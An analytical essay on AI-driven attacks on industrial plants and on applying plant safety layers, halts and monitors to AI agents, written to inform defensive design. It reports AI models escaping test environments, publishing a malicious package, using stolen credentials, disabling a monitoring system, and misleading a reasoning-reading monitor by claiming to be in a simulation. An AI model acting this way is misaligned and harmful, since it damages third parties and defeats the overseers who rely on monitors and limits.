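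The security company Dragos found no sign that the attacker in the Mexican intrusion had reached control systems, but that doesn't show which defence, if any, was responsible. Public accounts of the water attacks describe limited disruption without identifying what limited it. Automatic protection may have worked, staff may have switched to manual control, or the attackers may never have intended more. Each explanation would justify different spending. Utilities that publish what still worked during an attack would help others more than another general warning would.

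In the laboratory test, which offers the most direct comparison, network barriers mostly slowed the models, while a local setting on the motor drive prevented a physical action in one run. One blocked command is weak evidence, but it supports the sound principle that a limit at the equipment still applies after an intruder gets past the barriers between zones, as long as the intruder can't change it remotely. Mechanical devices such as the vessel's relief valve are the strongest form of such a limit.

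### A new kind of threat, or a cheaper one?

Several experts told Sabin that AI reduces the time and knowledge attackers need to exploit existing weaknesses in plants, but does not fundamentally change how they break in. The evidence from plants mostly supports this. According to Pogorelec, the models in the Booz Allen test relied mainly on default passwords and the devices' normal ways of communicating, as a skilled engineer could have done. Dragos found no new type of exploit in the Mexican case. Benny Czarny, head of the security company OPSWAT, told Infosecurity Magazine that the lesson is still to stop giving attackers a path to critical systems.

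Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that AI now carries out attacks itself, where before it only helped human attackers. Its strongest example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which an AI system found unknown vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and entered another company's network without human direction. No comparable attack on an industrial plant has come to light. But the break-in is evidence that AI can do more than repeat known attacks, and a model that can work out unfamiliar equipment by itself may have little difficulty moving from office networks to plants.

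AI companies' restrictions offer plants limited protection. Booz Allen (2026) found that every leading American provider it tested now restricts autonomous attacks. But the Chinese model GLM-5.3-Flash can run on an attacker's computer, where no provider can monitor it. It scored 70 for carrying out attacks on an office-type network, compared with 86 for the best American model.

AI also speeds up defenders' work. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2026) used an AI system to reproduce an attack of more than 100 steps on a simulated water treatment plant and strengthen the plant's defences, which took three hours instead of weeks. But a utility may have to wait for a planned shutdown to install such improvements, while an attacker can use a new tool immediately.

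On present evidence, attackers still use largely the same methods against plants, but two of the plants' protections have weakened. One is the shortage of people who understand industrial equipment. If expertise became easier to obtain and successful takeovers of the vessel's control system and trip became ten times as frequent, their contribution to the rupture risk would rise from 10 to 100 in a million per year. If intruders could not reach the trip, a tenfold increase in attacks on the control system would raise their contribution only from 0.044 to 0.44 in a million per year.

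The other is time, because a security team that needs an hour to investigate an alert can do little against an attack that takes 16 minutes. Monitoring is still useful against slower attacks and during the months of preparation that the August advisory describes. But a plant can no longer rely on people noticing an intruder before the controllers are reached, so it has to make sure that the trip still works after that happens.

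## Whether plant safety practice can govern AI agents

If an intruder in the control system cannot reach a pressure vessel's safety trip, an AI agent that makes a mistake in that system cannot reach it either. Some engineers and AI developers therefore propose letting agents act on infrastructure only within limits that the agents cannot alter and that simple, separate devices enforce. People would then widen the agents' authority in steps, reviewing each one.

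At first, the agent on the vessel might only read the instruments. After a review it could move the pressure target between 9.5 and 10.5 bar, and after a second review it could also start and stop the pump. A few lines of code in the ordinary PLC would reject any target outside that range. The 14 bar trip and the relief valve would stay as they are, with no connection to the agent.

### Who supports the proposal

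*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating an agent as "a fallible operator rather than as a safety controller". The paper comes from the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray research facility at Argonne National Laboratory where language-model agents already help run instruments. It doesn't count instructions in a prompt as a safety boundary, because the model may misinterpret them. It recommends setting limits on a motor's travel or speed in the device's built-in software or in the control system, which should reject a forbidden request before it reaches the hardware.

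They also recommend a gateway between the agent's computer and the control system. The gateway lets the agent read a named list of signals and change only the few its task requires. Nobody can lift this restriction by changing the agent's code. The agent may propose changes to its own procedures, but experts must test and approve each one and be able to reverse it. An X-ray instrument is an easier case than a chemical plant because it can usually stop without harm.

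Vyas and Mercangöz used the same arrangement in their simulated acetone plant, and the joint government guidance of December 2025 recommends limits that trigger a fallback to conventional control. AI laboratories have adopted parts of the idea for their own computers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes "defense in depth", which includes isolated test environments and close monitoring. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before any large reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally these would be safety cases like those in other hazardous industries, though OpenAI concedes that matching the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power is hard.

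Unlike plants, the laboratories count the model's training as one of the layers of protection. A plant would treat the agent's good behaviour as a reason to expect fewer demands on those layers, but would not count it as a layer.

*AI-native* control is a competing idea. In *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* (2026), agents write, test and revise the control programs, producing "a living system that evolves over time". *AI-Native Industrial Control Systems* (2026) contrasts this with current practice, in which AI works within boundaries that engineers set in advance. A plant could combine the two ideas by letting agents revise everything except the trip. But each revision could change how often the trip has to act, so each would need a management of change review, and the plant would lose much of the speed that makes AI-native control attractive.

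### Listing the hazards

Engineers can set limits only against harm they have thought of. For the vessel this is fairly easy, because they need to list only the dangerous physical conditions, not every mistake that could lead to them. The relief valve opens at 16 bar whether the cause is a stuck sensor or an agent that misunderstood its instructions. *Physical AI* (2026) likewise argues that when AI controls a robot or other machine, a wrong output need not cause harm if an independent safeguard can block it.

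The assumption fails for an agent with general software tools. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to find a hidden piece of data on a target machine. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

One model, Claude Mythos 5, found a disposable email service and used it to register with PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It then published a malicious package there. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic had never tested its models on an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. It has added such a test, but thinks other gaps in its testing are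 likely.

A plant can avoid much of this problem by giving the agent only a few outputs, each with a physical range, but this makes the agent less useful. If the owner also lets it order parts, email contractors or edit work orders, the list of possible harms becomes open-ended again.

### A grid has no safe state

Shutting off the feed makes the vessel safe, but no single command makes a power grid safe. Supply and demand must match every second, and cutting off customers is itself harmful. Disconnecting an overloaded line protects that line but pushes its load onto others. In August 2003, protective relays working as designed disconnected one line after another, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

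Power grids do have automatic devices that disconnect some customers when the frequency falls, to keep the power on for the rest. How many to disconnect depends on the condition of the grid at that moment, so a simple fixed limit is a much cruder safeguard for a grid than for the vessel.

A better option is to limit how much power the agent can shift. Suppose a grid keeps 1,000 megawatts in reserve in case its largest power station fails. If the agent can shift at most 100 megawatts, its worst mistake would use only a tenth of that reserve. But if 11 companies on the same grid use the same model with the same limit, and all their agents make that mistake at once, the grid could lose 1,100 megawatts, which is more than the reserve can cover.

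### How fast a halt has to be

Process safety time is the interval between a fault and the harmful event it would cause if no protection acted. Suppose the vessel's outlet valve closes when the pressure is 10 bar, and the pressure then rises by 0.25 bar per minute, reaching 16 bar after 24 minutes. The protection has to detect the problem, choose a response and complete it within that time.

According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the company's system of that name stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the system goes down, much as a fail-closed feed valve shuts when the power fails. But the 35 seconds start only at the decision, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that staff have 30 minutes to confirm that an alert is false before OpenAI halts the process. A dangerous process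 could therefore run for half an hour after the first alert.

OpenAI built this system for research computers, not for plants. The table shows what the same delays would mean elsewhere:

| Situation | Time available | Halt 35 seconds after the alert | Halt after a 30-minute review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault on a power grid | Often seconds or less | Too late | Too late |
| Failed reflux pump in the simulated acetone plant | About 7 minutes before the plant stops | In time | Too late |
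| Pressure vessel with its outlet closed | 24 minutes | In time | Too late |

The delays suit slow software tasks better. Each run in Anthropic's four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of work, so a halt after half an hour could have prevented much of the harm if a monitor had raised the alarm early.

A halt stops only the agent, even if it comes in time. If the agent has closed the vessel's outlet valve, the valve stays closed and the pressure keeps rising. Similarly, halting Mythos 5 would not have withdrawn its package from PyPI. In a plant, the halt must also transfer control to an ordinary control loop or trigger a trip, and that action must also fit within the process safety time.

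### Keeping the limits out of reach

The vessel's relief valve fully meets the requirement, because no software can change the force of its spring. A safety PLC meets it while its key is in the run position, but the key was not in that position during the Triton attack.

An AI agent can reach the software that monitors it much more easily than a process controller can reach a plant's separate safety system. Rao (2026) reports that some of OpenAI's agents disabled an internal system that monitored for misbehavior. A monitor that an agent can switch off may still catch mistakes, but a plant could not count it as a protection layer.

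In the Anthropic incidents, the barrier that should have isolated the test environments from the internet was missing before the models started work. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if it had been in place. The failure resembles the missing padlock at Buncefield, because in both cases people relied on a safeguard that nobody had checked. A simple proof test is to try to reach the internet from inside the environment before each run. A plant could test an agent's gateway in the same way, by sending a forbidden command while the valve is disconnected.

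An agent can also affect a trip through people. If an agent that plans maintenance persuades a manager to extend the trip's proof-test interval from one year to three, the trip's PFD triples even though the agent never touched the trip. An agent that drafts programs for the safety PLC can weaken the trip before anyone installs the program. Network drawings do not show these routes, so a review of the agent's authority should also cover the documents it writes and the decisions that depend on them.

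### Estimating how often an agent fails

Engineers get failure rates for valves and sensors from long service records, but AI agents have no comparable records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations.

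Nine in 43 is 21%, with a 95% confidence range of roughly 11 to 35%. This rate is a poor guide to other uses, because the task was to break into a network, the internet connection was deliberate and the usual safeguards were off. In Anthropic's imitation of its earlier incident, the same model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The two tests counted different things, but the gap shows that the result depends heavily on the situation.

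General evaluation methods for agents also measure safety on a different scale from plant safety practice. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) automatically gives an agent the lowest safety score if at least 20% of its actions are unsafe. The framework excludes real-time control because the tools for evaluating it are not mature enough, so this threshold was not meant for plants.

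Suppose an agent changes the vessel's pressure target ten times a day, or 3,650 times a year, and one change in 1,000 leads to a demand on the trip. That makes 3.65 demands a year. With yearly proof tests, the vessel would rupture about 64 times in a million years, more than six times the target. To keep demands at 0.1 a year, the plant would have to limit them to one in every 36,500 changes. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take about 110,000 changes without a demand, or 30 years with the same version of the model.

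The worst-case argument for the Yokkaichi valves also applies here. Engineers need failure rates only for the limiter and the pressure loop, which are ordinary equipment, if they can show that no sequence of targets between 9.5 and 10.5 bar brings the vessel near 14 bar. This must hold even when the agent changes the targets as fast as the limiter allows.

### Two checkers with the same blind spot

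Where no simple device can judge an action, developers often have a second AI model check it. Suppose two checking agents each miss one dangerous action in 100. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same action once in 10,000 times. If p is the chance that one checker misses an action, and β is the share of its misses that the other always makes too, the chance that both miss is approximately

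βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Suppose each of two checkers misses 1% of dangerous actions (p = 0.01) and a tenth of those misses have a cause common to both (β = 0.1). The probability that both miss an action is then 0.001 from common causes and 0.000081 from coincidence. Together they miss about one dangerous action in 925, compared with one in 10,000 if their misses were independent.

| Share of misses in common | Both checkers miss |
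|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 |
| 50% | 1 in 199 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

In the 10% case, adding a third checker with the same blind spot would reduce the rate of missed dangerous actions only from one in 925 to one in 999. Adding a fixed rule that misses one dangerous action in ten would reduce it to about one in 9,250. The rule is a much worse checker than the third model, but it helps more because its misses are independent of the models' misses.

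Software teams have long known that separately written programs can share mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and the safety engineer Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of one program. In a million tests, versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Language models show a similar pattern. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The most accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The 60% figure makes a β of 1% hard to believe, although it is not itself an estimate of β, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong.

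Checkers can also fail together when one reads what the other wrote. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught its incidents and found that one type, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning convinced it that the environment was simulated. Separate copies of Mythos 5 shown only single results from the incident, without the earlier reasoning, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. A checker for a plant should therefore receive the instrument readings and the proposed action, but not the agent's explanation. Anthropic's new monitors, which block actions in real time, reliably caught such behaviour in tests, though the company already knew what to look for.

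### When an incident cannot be repeated

Belliardi worries that incidents may not repeat, that agents can change roles, that their risk is hard to quantify and that audits may be impossible. Engineers may also have to retrain the whole model instead of patching one faulty component.

A change in an agent's role is the easiest of these to prevent. If an agent is only allowed to advise, a gateway without write access keeps it in that role whatever it tries to do. An agent that can create other agents or use several accounts is harder to confine, because the owner has to apply the same limits to each agent and account.

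Audits can establish what an agent did. Du and colleagues want a record of every command with its sender, values and result. Finding out why the agent did it is much harder. In July 2026 Anthropic concluded from its models' written reasoning that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that conclusion and said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. Belliardi suggests documenting an agent's reasons to help auditors, but auditors must still check those stated reasons.

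Investigators can partly replace reproduction of an incident with repeated trials. One of Anthropic's research models stopped its attack as soon as it identified the target as real. When the company restarted the model from various points in the record, the model usually continued the attack. The repeated runs showed that it had stopped largely by luck, which a single reproduction might have missed. To run such trials, a plant would need to save the model version and all its inputs, and have a simulator accurate enough to replay the event.

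IEC is preparing IEC 63718, a series of standards on industrial agents. Belliardi lists five initial parts: fundamentals, development, application, design patterns and performance indicators. According to IEC's *Agents in industrial automation*, the first part will explain what agents are, how to build systems of them and when they are worth considering. A separate IEC proposal titles the second part "Use Cases" instead of "Development", so the plan is still changing. None of the five titles mentions safety, although Belliardi says functional safety and cybersecurity need to be considered in the series from the start.

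The engineering association IEEE (2020) recommends a method for choosing how software agents connect to low-level automation. Its *Standard for a System Architecture of Industrial Intelligent Agents* (2026), a project approved in February, will define types of agents, their roles and the flow of data between them. Clear roles would help a plant write down what an agent may do, but the plant would still need separate equipment to enforce those limits.

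### Accidents without a failed part

Leveson, of MIT, has a more basic objection to how plants calculate risk. The calculations count failed parts, but Leveson thinks many accidents come from parts that work as designed and interact badly.

Leveson describes a chemical reactor whose computer controlled both the catalyst and the cooling water. If a fault occurred, the computer was supposed to sound an alarm and leave every setting unchanged. It received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil just after catalyst had entered the reactor, when it had only begun to increase the cooling. As specified, it kept the cooling at that low rate. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air through the relief valve. Halting an AI agent halfway through a series of actions could also leave a system in an unsafe state.

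Leveson's alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The analyst lists the commands that each person or machine can give and asks when each would be dangerous, for example if it came too late or not at all. The analyst then looks for possible causes. A common one is that the controller has a wrong picture of the process. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies STPA to AI agents. In one scenario, an agent has to flag every conversation containing a certain term, and learns that doing so will produce more false alarms than the available staff can check.

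The method also finds problems in the link between an agent and a plant. Suppose an agent sends the command "open the valve by another 10%" and receives no reply. Du and colleagues point out that the command may still have been carried out. If the agent sends it again, the valve may open by 20%, even though the agent, the network and the valve have all worked as designed. A command that gives the final position, such as "open to 40%", is safe to repeat.

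Defenders of protection layers can reply that a relief valve works whatever caused the pressure, even an interaction that nobody foresaw. The reactor in Leveson's example released its contents but did not burst. Simple devices also have fewer ways to interact than software does, which is a good reason to keep the limits simple. This reply is convincing for the reactor but weaker for a power grid, where the protective devices themselves spread the 2003 blackout.

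Engineers can combine the methods by using STPA to decide which limits an agent needs, then calculating how reliable the devices that enforce those limits must be. If they skip STPA, they may build a very reliable device that limits the wrong quantity.

### Evidence for wider authority

The Fraunhofer assistant for PLC programming already lets an engineer control each step in its access. For an agent that runs a plant, each expansion of access also requires evidence that the agent handled its previous access well. Plants normally get much of their evidence from simulators, but the Anthropic incidents cast doubt on simulator evidence for language models.

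Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation while it acted on real systems. When Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions in about 30% of the simulated repeats, always after stating correctly that the environment was simulated. An agent could thus behave recklessly in a plant simulator but carefully on the real plant, or behave recklessly on the real plant because it mistakes it for a simulator.

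Trials on the real plant avoid this uncertainty, and very narrow limits keep the agent's mistakes from doing much damage. The trials also show how often the limiter rejects the agent's targets. If an agent sends ten pressure targets a day for a month and the limiter rejects none of the 300, the owner can be 95% confident that the agent sends a forbidden target less than 1% of the time, provided that conditions stay similar. That evidence is far too weak to justify removing the limiter, but it may be enough to justify widening the range slightly.

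A new version of the model should return to the first step, even if it seems better. Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions less than half as often as Mythos 5 in Anthropic's imitation of the incident, but the next version could be worse.
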